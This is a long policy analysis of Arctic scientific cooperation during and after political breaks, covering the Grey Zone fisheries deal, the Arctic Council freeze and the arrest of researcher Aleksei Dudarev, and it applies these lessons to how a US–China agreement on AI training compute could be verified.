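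The result was the Grey Zone Agreement, which took effect in 1978. It covers 67,500 square kilometres, including some undisputed water on each side, and lets each country license vessels there and police only the vessels it has licensed. A Norwegian skipper therefore never had to submit to a Soviet inspector in water that Norway claimed. In exchange, Norway accepted a zone that took in much more of its own undisputed water than of the Soviet Union's. Its parliament approved the agreement by a narrow majority after a bitter debate.

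Trading quotas gave Norway and the Soviet Union a practical reason to stay in the arrangement, because leaving would have hurt their own fishing industries every season. The Soviet Union gave up some of its cod and other valuable species in return for larger quantities of fish such as blue whiting from Norwegian waters. Its vessels could also catch about half of their quota of cod and similar fish in Norway's zone, where the fish are larger, so fewer are needed to fill a quota. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union, and Norway and Russia did not agree on a boundary until 2010.

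The diplomacy held up better than the cod stock, which declined. In 1989, after repeated warnings from scientists, the Joint Norwegian–Russian Fisheries Commission set its lowest cod quota ever, 160,000 tons. Natural changes in temperature and food supply also affect the stock, so the low quota does not show that the commission caused the decline. Still, the case shows that cooperation can last for years without achieving its purpose.

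Letting each country police its own vessels also had a weakness. Soviet authorities had checked captains' catch reports against deliveries to processing plants, but this check broke down in the early 1990s, when most Russian vessels began landing their fish abroad. As much as a quarter of the 1992 catch exceeded the quotas and went unreported, and Russian vessels took most of this excess. Norway then persuaded Russia to exchange landing records and inspection reports, which the two countries could have required from the beginning.

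### Conway's four criteria

Conway draws four criteria from these cases for judging whether a cooperation is likely to work. The first is national security sensitivity, meaning how governments weigh the benefit of receiving data against the danger of revealing their own. The second is scientific consensus on the main problem and the research it needs. The third is scientific autonomy, meaning experts' freedom to work out solutions without undue political interference. The fourth is institutional form. Conway favours narrow, flexible arrangements that are run by technical experts and leave room for unequal contributions and later bargaining.

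The criteria come from these cases, so the cases cannot confirm them. Conway picked three successes after the fact, while acknowledging that Cold War cooperation in the Arctic was "often unsuccessful". The cases can still show which criteria would help an organiser and which are too loose to be useful.

Security sensitivity is the most useful of the four if an organiser applies it to each kind of data separately. Geophysics as a whole was highly sensitive, yet it produced the largest exchange. The rivals shared ordinary weather readings but not seismic records. Polar bear research was barely sensitive. In the Barents Sea, the negotiators dealt only with fish because submarine activity there was sensitive.

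Consensus helped in all three cases, but the parties only had to agree that a problem existed. American and Soviet officials spent years disagreeing about how to protect polar bears after their scientists had agreed that the animals needed protection.

The evidence that autonomy for scientists and technical officials leads to success is weaker. Scientists lobbied for the Geophysical Year and drafted much of the polar bear agreement, but Soviet scientists could not join the Geophysical Year until the political leadership changed. The Soviet fisheries minister and a Norwegian cabinet minister, Evensen, led the Barents Sea talks, and Conway describes them as technical officials with freedom to bargain. But the Fridtjof Nansen Institute's *The Grey Zone Agreement of 1978* (2009) concludes that strategic foreign policy concerns decided the matter for the Norwegian government. Evensen had room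 to negotiate because his government badly wanted a settlement, so his autonomy was more a result of political will than a separate cause of success.

Institutional form is the hardest criterion to test because the three cases differed so much. The Geophysical Year had central archives, the polar bear agreement left nearly everything to national governments, and the fisheries had a standing commission that met every year. If all three count as suitably flexible, it is hard to say what would not. The advice to keep the scope narrow and allow unequal contributions is more specific and better supported.

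### Cooperation that failed

Failures under similar conditions are a better test. The dispute over satellite data is especially useful because it arose inside the Geophysical Year, with the same host and many of the same people. Exchange of satellite data failed, while exchange on most other subjects worked. The satellite data were more sensitive, which supports Conway's first criterion. But rocket engineers from military establishments dominated the Soviet satellite programme, and the Soviet scientific committee had little say in it, so a lack of autonomy could also explain the failure.

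An earlier case fits the criteria less well. In September 1950 the International Astronomical Union, an international body of individual scientists, accepted a Soviet invitation to hold its next assembly in Leningrad. The meeting would not have required anyone to hand over secret data. After China entered the Korean War, the union's Swedish president decided that the meeting might not be able to go ahead as planned, and the astronomers met in Rome in 1952 instead, over Soviet protests. The Barents Sea talks survived a spy scandal and armed boardings, but this meeting was moved because of a distant war. The most likely reason is that both governments needed a fisheries agreement, while no government needed astronomers to meet in Leningrad.

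Before 1975, a larger group of countries tried to manage fishing across the Northeast Atlantic, an effort Hammer and Hoel call "rather unsuccessful". It dealt with many of the same fish as the later Barents Sea arrangement and could draw on the same international council for science. The later arrangement had only two main members, so, as Stokke points out, a government could no longer blame poor results on a crowd of other countries. But the 200-mile zones arrived at about the same time and gave the two governments legal control over most of the sea, so the smaller membership can't fully explain the better results.

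The American and Russian governments lacked that legal control in part of the Bering Sea, between Alaska and Siberia. Fleets overfished pollock in the "Doughnut Hole", a patch of high seas surrounded by the two countries' zones. Both governments knew that the fishing was destroying the stock but did not regulate it, partly because international law gave them no clear right to act against other countries' ships. Conway's criteria cover relations between the cooperating governments, but not whether those governments control the activity. An agreement between the United States and China on AI would have the same gap in control if developers could move the restricted work to a third country.

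## Keeping a scientific body working after a political break

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council announced that they were pausing their participation. Governments that already distrusted each other had designed the Cold War exchanges with that distrust in mind. The Council was founded in 1996, when relations were good, and its members had not agreed how to work together if relations broke down. They had to improvise, and it took about two years to get experts from all eight countries back into the same meeting, even by video.

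### From a full stop to video meetings

Russia held the Council's rotating chair in March 2022, so continuing its work would have meant working under Russian leadership. The seven governments promised to consider "the necessary modalities" for continuing the Council's work, but set no date or condition for resuming it.

In June 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia restarted the projects in which Russia had no direct part and left the rest on hold. This let about 60 per cent of all projects continue, according to the Belfer Center, which cites an op-ed on the website of the American embassy in Norway.

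Norway took over the chair of the Arctic Council in May 2023 after discreet talks with Moscow. That September, after repeated talks with both sides, it issued guidelines that let the six working groups do business in writing. In February 2024 the Council announced that the groups could hold regular meetings again, with Russian experts and the six Indigenous organisations taking part, but only by video.

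In the same month, Russia announced it had suspended its payments to the Council. The Belfer Center dates the suspension to 2022, so the money may have stopped well before the announcement. Russia's share of the secretariat's costs was modest, and Russia remained a member. But it had left a similar forum, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, in September 2023, so the other governments could not assume it would stay.

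Denmark took the chair in May 2025, and the eight states approved work plans with 41 projects for the next two years, including the first new projects since the invasion. By then the United States, like Russia, was a difficult member. The Trump administration objected to any direct mention of "climate change" in the document that marked the handover. Later in 2025 Russia blocked a search and rescue workshop that the Netherlands had offered to host.

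Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, now leads the Danish kingdom's chairship of the Arctic Council, according to Ophaug's *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation* (2026). In late September 2026 the working groups were still meeting only remotely, and the senior officials who used to supervise them were not meeting at all. On 5 December, Sputnik's *专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话* (2026) quoted Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, as saying that restarting substantive dialogue soon was almost impossible. She added that Russia's new Arctic strategy gives more weight to security.

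### What the missing stations cost

Conway reports that by May 2024 all of the International Arctic Science Committee's environmental monitoring bases in Russia, nearly a third of the total, were offline. Russia has about half of the Arctic's land. Satellites can observe some of it, but they cannot fully replace measurements on the ground.

López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, estimated how much losing data from Russian stations biases the view of the Arctic. They studied INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, which has 94 stations, 21 of them in Russia. They assessed how well 60 locations north of 59° north, 17 of them Russian, represent the land Arctic as a whole.

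Nobody has measured the whole Arctic on the ground, so the researchers took its conditions from eight climate models. They compared conditions at the stations with those across the region for eight variables, first with the Russian stations and then without them. Their measure, D, is the largest gap between the two distributions at any value. For example, if 40 per cent of the stations but only 20 per cent of the region are warmer than a certain temperature, the gap at that temperature is 0.2. D is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap.

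For comparison, the researchers calculated D between the Arctic of 2016–2020 and the Arctic that the models project for 2096–2100 if emissions stay very high. The average results were as follows.

| Variable | D, all 60 stations | D, without the 17 Russian stations | D, projected change by 2096–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Precipitation | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
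| Snow depth | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Soil moisture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Vegetation biomass | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soil carbon | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Plant growth (net primary productivity) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Carbon released by decomposition | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The network was biased before the war, and losing the Russian stations made the bias worse on every variable. Without them, the mismatch in vegetation biomass is as large as the change the models project over nearly 80 years. The paper's claim is that the increase caused by excluding Russia is itself as large as the projected change, but for biomass and precipitation its figures support this only for the total mismatch, more than half of which existed before the exclusion. For soil carbon, the increase alone is larger than the projected change.

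A scientist who simply averaged data from the remaining, non-Russian stations would underestimate how much carbon the Arctic's plants and soils contain. The typical remaining station is at a site where plants hold about 0.16 kilograms of carbon per square metre. With the Russian stations included, the figure was 0.35, and for the whole region it is 0.56. The remaining sites are also about three degrees warmer than the region as a whole. About half of the network's stations in the northern conifer forests were Russian, and without them it has none in the Siberian taiga.

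These figures describe where the stations are, not the error in any published climate forecast, and the models used as the benchmark have large uncertainties, especially about carbon on land. A smaller sample also tends to give a larger D by chance, but this explains only a small part of the result. A rough calculation suggests that removing 17 stations at random from samples of this size would add about 0.02, while removing the Russian ones added between 0.06 and 0.11.

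Some national funding agencies no longer pay for work with Russian experts, and some researchers have lost their contracts after visiting Russia, so many Western scientists cannot get to field sites there. The eight governments' 2017 agreement on scientific access did little to prevent this, because its obligations are weak and it doesn't provide for a reduced level of cooperation when full cooperation breaks down.

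The projects that continued have also slowed down. Working group officials told the Belfer Center's researchers that progress was inconsistent. The members' time zones are so far apart that a video meeting of more than a few hours falls at night for someone. Video from remote communities freezes, and observer countries, which used to contribute actively during in-person meetings and in informal conversations around them, can do very little on a call.

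Some cooperation survived. In 2025, Norwegian, Russian and American researchers produced an assessment of radioactivity in the Arctic, a subject on which the Soviet Union had refused to share information during the International Geophysical Year. Russian scientists also took part in the International Arctic Science Committee's long-term research planning between 2022 and 2026.

### Why the working groups outlasted the ministers

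The seven Western governments had ruled out all political-level contact with Russia because Moscow could present it as a sign that relations were returning to normal. A meeting between their foreign ministers and Sergey Lavrov would have been much more useful to Moscow for that purpose than a video call between pollution chemists.

The working groups were also easier to run without full agreement among governments. They had their own chairs, secretariats and expert subgroups, and many of their projects did not need Russia. Much of their work is drafting reports, which people can do by correspondence. They had long used tacit approval, under which a draft becomes final unless somebody objects by a set date. The pandemic had already moved the Council's meetings online in 2020, so the online meetings that revived the groups in 2024 were familiar.

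Technical subject matter only partly explains which bodies keep meeting. Government delegates from Russia and the Western Arctic states have met in person every year since 2021 under a treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The Belfer Center's brief asks why the Council's experts should face a stricter rule than those delegates. The most likely reason is that the fisheries meetings attract little attention, while the Council is the best-known symbol of Arctic cooperation, so its meetings carry a political message. If so, an obscure body with a narrow task is more likely to survive a crisis than a prestigious one.

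The loss of political meetings has weakened the groups. Before 2022, senior officials from the eight countries met two or three times a year to hear how projects were going and give the groups direction. The chairs now have to do most of this themselves, and member governments propose fewer new projects. The approval of the 2025 work plans shows that the groups can get a new mandate without a ministerial meeting, but it took more than three years, and nobody with authority over all eight delegations now checks whether the work gets done.

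### The risk to individual scientists

On 14 January 2026, the Russian authorities arrested Aleksei Dudarev, a public health researcher in St Petersburg, for treason. He had contributed for about two decades to the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme, the Council's working group on pollution and climate. He surveyed and interviewed people in Russia's far north, took blood samples, and published his findings on their exposure to pollution.

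The authorities allege that some of Dudarev's reports for the programme contain sensitive information that Norwegian intelligence could use. They have not said which reports or what information, and Russian courts try treason cases behind closed doors. Dudarev denies the charge and faces up to life in prison. Norway's armed forces said they had no role in or knowledge of the case, according to Benson and Boumeester's *He Researched Public Health in the Arctic. Russia Says It Was Treason* (2026), an investigation for The Moscow Times. The programme's executive secretary, Rolf Rødven, confirmed to The Barents Observer that Dudarev had contributed to its reports. Dudarev's son says his father never held a security clearance or signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to *Winter is coming* (2026) by the exiled Russian science outlet T-invariant.

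Outsiders can only guess at the motive. Pál Weihe, who co-chaired the health group that Dudarev sat on, suspects that polluters disliked seeing the consequences of their pollution documented. Ilya Shumanov, who co-founded an organisation that investigates the Russian Arctic, thinks the findings contradicted the official claim that all is well there. A spokesperson for the rights group OVD-Info pointed out that Russia has also prosecuted scientists whose subjects had nothing to do with politics. This weakens both explanations and means that a harmless topic offers limited protection.

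The case is part of a wider crackdown. By T-invariant's count, more than 30 scientists were in Russian prisons on treason, espionage or similar charges before this year's arrests. In September 2025 Russia also passed a law that lets the security services monitor contacts between its scientific institutions and foreign organisations. Visiting Russia is also dangerous for some researchers. Officers detained Nikolai Zyuzev, a scholar with Russian and Canadian citizenship, on a trip to his home region of Komi, and a court sentenced him to seven years for treason (Krivtsova, 2026, *Scholar Nikolai Zyuzev sentenced to 7 years in prison for treason*). His case has no known link to the Arctic Council.

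Western researchers risk their grants and contracts, a much smaller danger than Russian researchers face. But the restrictions on the two sides reinforce each other. When a Norwegian university discourages contact and a Russian security service punishes it, collaborations will end even though neither government has formally banned them.

Dudarev's arrest also shows a weakness in the common advice, which Conway gives, to keep up informal networks when official channels close. In February 2023, when the Council's working groups had no official contact with Russia, Dudarev was still writing to colleagues abroad about articles they had prepared together. This informal contact kept the research going, but it left him without any current government approval to cite. Colleagues in safer countries should let the person at greater risk decide how much contact to have.

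### The dispute over the suspension

The Western Arctic governments argue that more contact with Russia would be a concession, because it would make relations look normal and undermine the effort to isolate Russia while it continues its aggression in Ukraine. Their argument can hold even if the pause did not change Russian policy. A government may refuse to let a state that attacks its neighbour keep all the benefits of membership in a shared institution, just as it may refuse to trade with that state. In March 2022 nobody could know how long the war would last, and little data would have been lost in a pause of a few months.

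Critics reply that the seven governments are harming their own interests. Permafrost thaw in Siberia affects the climate everywhere, and the Council was the best way to get Russian data about it. Western officials already meet with Russians in the United Nations and its shipping agency, so the stricter rule in the Arctic does little to isolate Russia. Conway adds that in some ways scientists have less freedom to cooperate now than they had during the Cold War.

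The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Belfer Center's brief acknowledges that "business as usual" is impossible during the war and probably for some time afterwards. It proposes modest changes, such as letting each working group meet in person once during the Danish chairship, perhaps alongside another organisation's conference.

Russia's official position is that the West froze the Arctic Council and should unfreeze it. In September 2026, Vladislav Maslennikov, who heads the Foreign Ministry's department of European issues, told the state news agency that the freeze was seriously harming the Council's effectiveness and authority, and that Russia would try to restore its full work. He cited the suspended political dialogue, the lack of meetings of senior officials and an unused project fund (Sputnik, *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council*, 2026). Earlier that month he had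 denied that Russia wanted to replace the Council with other forums (Sputnik, *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms*, 2026).

His description of the Council's condition is accurate and matches the Belfer Center's, but it is incomplete as an explanation. It omits the invasion that prompted the freeze, the payments Russia withheld, the workshop Russia blocked, and the arrest of a scientist for work the Council had published.

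Settling the dispute would require knowing whether halting joint work on permafrost and pollution put any pressure on Moscow, and how much knowledge the seven could have saved by continuing. Neither side has produced evidence that the halt put pressure on Moscow. Since the invasion, Russia has withheld ocean and weather data it considers sensitive and made scientists submit papers to censors before publication, so some of the data would have been lost even if the seven had continued. The station study removes all the Russian sites, so it cannot separate these losses from those caused by Western decisions.

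On the available evidence, the suspension of political meetings is easy to defend because it sent the intended message and did little direct harm to science. The long halt in technical contact is harder to justify. By early 2024 the seven governments had decided that they could hold video meetings with Russian experts while still isolating Russia, and they had known how to hold such meetings since 2020. Having experts work under a Russian chair may have been unacceptable, but Russia's term ended in 2023, so this would explain only the first fourteen months of the delay.

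### Terms to agree before a break

Conway proposes that governments define levels of cooperation in advance, from a minimal exchange of data through limited joint projects to full collaboration under a treaty, with clear triggers for moving between them. The Arctic Council ended up with similar levels, but it had to negotiate each step during a war. It restarted projects without Russia after three months, allowed written exchanges after eighteen months and allowed video meetings after almost two years.

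Conway does not say what the triggers should be. The Arctic experience suggests that they should not depend on blame, because Russia and the other seven Arctic states still disagree about who caused the freeze. Triggers based on elapsed time would work better. The rules could let any member suspend political meetings at once, while technical contact dropped to written exchange and returned to video after six months unless a majority voted against it. States that wanted a longer pause would have to keep voting for it. In 2022, contact stopped by default, and somebody had to negotiate every exception. Governments could still ignore such a rule if they were angry enough, but they would have to do so openly.

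The rules should also cover the case in which the state that causes the crisis holds the chair, as Russia did in the Council. An automatic handover to the next country in line would have spared the other members from choosing between Russian leadership and a complete stop. The agreement also needs a rule for funding. Some Russian contributions are still frozen in the Council's project fund, which had mostly paid for environmental clean-ups in the Russian Arctic. An agreement could state in advance which projects may keep spending such contributions during a break.

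Conway suggests putting data in escrow, where a third party stores the records and releases them on agreed terms. India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are possible hosts because they have working relations with Russia and are interested in the Arctic. Governments would have to deposit records routinely while relations were good, since a government in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to start sending them.

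Escrow protects only data that has already been deposited, so if Moscow orders a station to stop transmitting, the record will have a gap. The participants could agree that stations will keep measuring during a break and save the results locally in a common format, so that scientists can fill the gap later. Conway recommends planning shared standards and drafting protocols for restarting stations, data exchanges and field visits. Without such preparation, temperature readings from before and after the break may come from different instruments and no longer be comparable.

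No published proposal deals adequately with the danger to people like Dudarev. Each government could partly remedy this by approving in writing the types of data its scientists may share, and promising not to prosecute anyone for sharing them while the approval was in force. This remedy is inferred here from his case. Researchers in a joint AI safety programme would need the same protection. A security service could still ignore the promise in a closed court, but the other governments would then know that the state had broken a specific commitment, and they could refuse to resume fuller cooperation until the scientist was released.

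## Deciding what to check in AI development

Two governments that wanted to limit AI could count chips, cap the size of training runs, restrict what data centres do, or set a ceiling on what finished models can do. A ceiling on abilities would address people's fears most directly but would be the hardest to check. Chips are much easier to check, but they do no harm by themselves. The most detailed proposals focus on the computing that goes into a model, because outsiders can partly observe it and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

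### What an agreement could limit

AI chips are processors specialised for the calculations that train and run models. Inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and see which ones share a network. Chips differ in speed, so an agreement needs a common unit, such as the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Inspectors can work out from the total how much computing a country could do, but not what it is using the chips for.

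The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A monitor has to calculate this from the number of chips, their speed and the time they spent on the run, or else trust the operator's logs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI until someone can make it safe. The draft requires monitoring and approval for runs above 10²² operations and bans runs above 10²⁴. The paper estimates that sixteen H100 chips working at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train its V3 model.

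A limit on what a data centre computes is harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or forecast the weather. A power meter can show that the chips are running but not what they are computing, much as inspectors in Antarctica can see an antenna without learning who uses it.

Testers can measure a finished model's abilities by giving it tasks, for instance to find out how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. But the test comes after training, when somebody may already have copied the model, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities beforehand. The developer could also show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. Checking compliance with a rule about abilities therefore still requires knowing which model, data and code the developer actually used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying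 International Agreements on AI*, consider establishing this a large part of verifying any rule. They also warn that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Finding hidden data centres

In Baker and colleagues' analysis, monitors must confirm both that the computing a state declared was what the state said it was and that there is no undeclared computing elsewhere.

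Governments can already look for undeclared data centres. Most AI chips come from Taiwan through a supply chain with few producers, so sales and shipping records show where many of them went. The records are less helpful for chips that were smuggled or made domestically. Satellite pictures and power data reveal the largest sites. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

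Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with the power of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

These estimates suggest that the limit proposed with them would be hard to enforce. At the assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days while drawing less than one megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. A government could therefore break the rule at a site its rival might never notice. A higher limit is easier to police from outside. To reach 10²⁷ operations, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years and 100,000 would need about four months. Satellite images, power data and supply records could therefore provide much of the evidence needed to check a cap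 on very large runs today, but they are inadequate for a cap near 10²⁴.

A developer might get around even the higher cap by splitting one run among many small data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published from Oxford in July 2025, deliberately assumes that this will work with little loss of efficiency. If this is right, monitors cannot ignore small sites under any cap.

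### Checking declared work

Inspectors could visit declared data centres now. They can compare the chips with a register, look for unlisted cables and confirm that equipment is switched off. However, they cannot tell what a working chip is calculating just by looking at it. They also cannot fully verify the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they could miss a hidden function.

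Several kinds of device could record what the chips do. Some leading chips already include confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and can certify which software is running. Monitors could also attach network taps, which intercept the data that chips send each other, or sensors that measure power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent all of these until researchers solve many remaining problems. Each side would also have to trust equipment that the other might have designed. A Chinese official has little reason to believe a certificate from an Nvidia chip, and an American official would have the same doubt about one from a Huawei chip.

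Monitors could also use a developer's records of a declared training run to re-run selected parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Matching results would be evidence that those parts took place as declared. Monitors would then compare the computing needed for all the declared work with the total estimated from the power sensors. A large difference could mean that the chips had also done undeclared work. The method is not ready, because a dishonest developer might design code and data to fool the monitors, and the trusted computers still have to be built.

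Protected reporting by staff needs no new technology. A government could let employees report violations confidentially to an international body, and inspectors could interview the people who run the data centres. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and whether they are actually protected. Russia charged Aleksei Dudarev with treason over work the Arctic Council had published, and someone who exposed a secret AI project would probably face greater danger.

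Inventories, supply records, satellite and power data, site visits and staff reporting can therefore be used now, though with the gaps already described. Confidential computing is available but not secure enough to rely on against a determined state. The other devices and partial re-running need development.

### Three estimates of how long preparation would take

The three proposals differ in the amount of computing they try to cover, which explains much of the difference in what they require.

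| Proposal | Computing covered | Main checks | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Large and small data centres, including secret and military ones | Confidential computing or network devices, with a neutral data centre for tests | A few years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of advanced chips used for several months | Chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Little for staff-based checks; no date for devices |
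| Scher and colleagues | Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s | A chip register, inspectors on site and limits on research | 120 days to register and consolidate chips; two to five years for secure features on chips |

The draft treaty would give each government 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and to gather them in declared facilities. This is a legal deadline, not an engineering estimate of how long the work would take. Each government would then have to update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.

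Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. Harack and colleagues judged in the same year that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but could be after five years of serious effort. These views can be reconciled, because the two proposals differ in how much they would reveal to inspectors. The draft treaty can start early because it gives inspectors very broad access. Before a training run above 10²² operations, a developer would have to make all its training code and data available under supervision, and an American and a Chinese inspector on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they had read. Harack and colleagues require a system that could cover even intelligence agencies without exposing their secrets,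 and the technology for that will take longer to develop.

Baker and colleagues also disagree with Harack and colleagues about evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues say that each of their six layers, including whistleblower programmes and interviews, could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable, and too risky for security, to carry an agreement alone. Harack and colleagues' caution is better founded, because a government running a secret project would choose people unlikely to talk, and Baker and colleagues themselves describe the effectiveness of the staff-based layers as unclear.

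How soon devices could be ready depends largely on whether engineers build them into chips or place them nearby. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort might produce external devices in as little as several months. This estimate is hopeful, because they admit that the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale are unknown. They consider new features inside chips technically challenging, and expect that chips with these features, once designed, would need several years to become a meaningful part of all AI computing. Scher and colleagues give a range of two to five years for secure chip features, which they take from an earlier study. They think retrofitting existing chips might then take another one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

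Growth in chip production makes it more attractive to wait for chips with a new monitoring feature. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be about six times larger in two years, and chips with the feature could soon provide most of the world's AI computing. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Existing chips would keep their computing power as new ones were built, so inspectors would still have to find them.

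### Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets

A government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying with an agreement, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The draft treaty's inspectors would face this problem, which is much older than AI. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, arms control scholars whose argument Daley summarises, use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites and spies are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

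Fixed missile silos avoid much of this. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that silos are large, stay in one place and look fairly different from civilian buildings. A satellite can count them without revealing how the missiles work. They put biological weapons at the other extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines it may also learn a company's trade secrets. Daley adds that this problem was only one reason the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Governments also quarrelled over export controls and research on defences.

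For inspectors, AI chips fall somewhere between missiles and fermenters. A large data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but seeing it does not show whether anyone has broken a rule. The same building may be used for commercial products, military projects and permitted research. Its use can also change much faster than a silo's, because operators can replace one job with another in minutes without moving any chips.

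Checking the size of a declared run could require details of the chips, their connections, how busy they are and what they are calculating. Daley explains that a rival could use these details to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Even a series of reports giving only total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

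He describes how fear of spying can lead a government to restrict the data it provides. Its rival is then less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which worsens the original fear. Better monitoring technology can speed up this cycle, because a tool that detects more violations may also uncover more secrets.

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that aims to let a developer prove it followed the rules without showing its model to a rival. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for the data, code and model used in each job. The commitment is a short string that does not reveal the material but would no longer match if somebody changed it. The developer later puts the material itself into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and checked. Computers there check that it matches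 the commitment and test whether the job followed the rules. Only the results leave the neutral centre, so the model stays hidden from the rival and the tests from the developer.

No such neutral data centre exists yet, and the scheme relies on both governments inspecting all the equipment and watching it continuously. It also covers only known chips, so states would still need inventories and searches for hidden sites. Daley calls separating proof from secrets "filterability" and considers it unproven against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole agreement would combine many tasks, and a rival could compare the results with its own intelligence.

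Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, a useful step that needs no new technology. An inspector at a purely commercial site can learn much less about military secrets than one who has to walk past a weapons laboratory. Governments are now building many large data centres or approving plans for them, and separating them from military equipment will be cheaper before construction than afterwards.

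### Why training compute is becoming a weaker measure

Training compute became a popular measure because larger runs have generally produced more capable models and need a lot of visible equipment. Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Sudden advances can cut it by more than that, and the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, may have cut it by a factor of seven.

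If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years. The sixteen H100s that need two years to train it today could then do so in about 27 days. The draft treaty would still require approval for that run but would no longer ban it, even though the model would be just as capable.

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. At the same rate, the relevant data centre would shrink in only about two years from 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably find, to around 1,000, which they might miss. This is why the draft also bans much of the research that makes training more efficient. The logic is sound if the aim is to stop progress for decades, but inspectors would have to judge what scientists are working on, which is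 far more intrusive than counting chips.

Developers can also improve results by using more computation after training. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and more computation at that stage can give it abilities it would not otherwise show. A training cap does not limit this later computation. Covering it would mean monitoring everyday use of AI as well as a few very large training runs, which would pose a much greater risk to the privacy of users and companies.

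The problem is worse when a company keeps a powerful model for its own use. Outsiders cannot access the model to test it, and rules that apply on public release never take effect. The company could also use the model to find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training. Negotiators should therefore require testing at the end of training or at the first internal use, instead of at public release.

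Existing models are another gap. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

Daley still defends training compute as a measure for the near term, since a large run uses visible resources and produces evidence before the model is finished. He treats compute as a warning sign rather than a lasting measure of ability, and expects that governments will have to replace it. An agreement could set a date for revising the measure and state what happens if the parties cannot agree. The lapse of the Antarctic krill rule suggests that a stricter cap should then take effect automatically unless both governments agree on a different one. This is an inference from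 the fishing dispute, and the automatic cap would work only while monitors could still find the smaller sites.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had announced no limits on chips, training runs or model abilities.

After his May summit with President Xi in Beijing, President Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system there, but chip export controls were not on the agenda (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington,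 and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

Trump was less enthusiastic within days. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal in early October, along with a voluntary safety accord between six American technology companies. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development.

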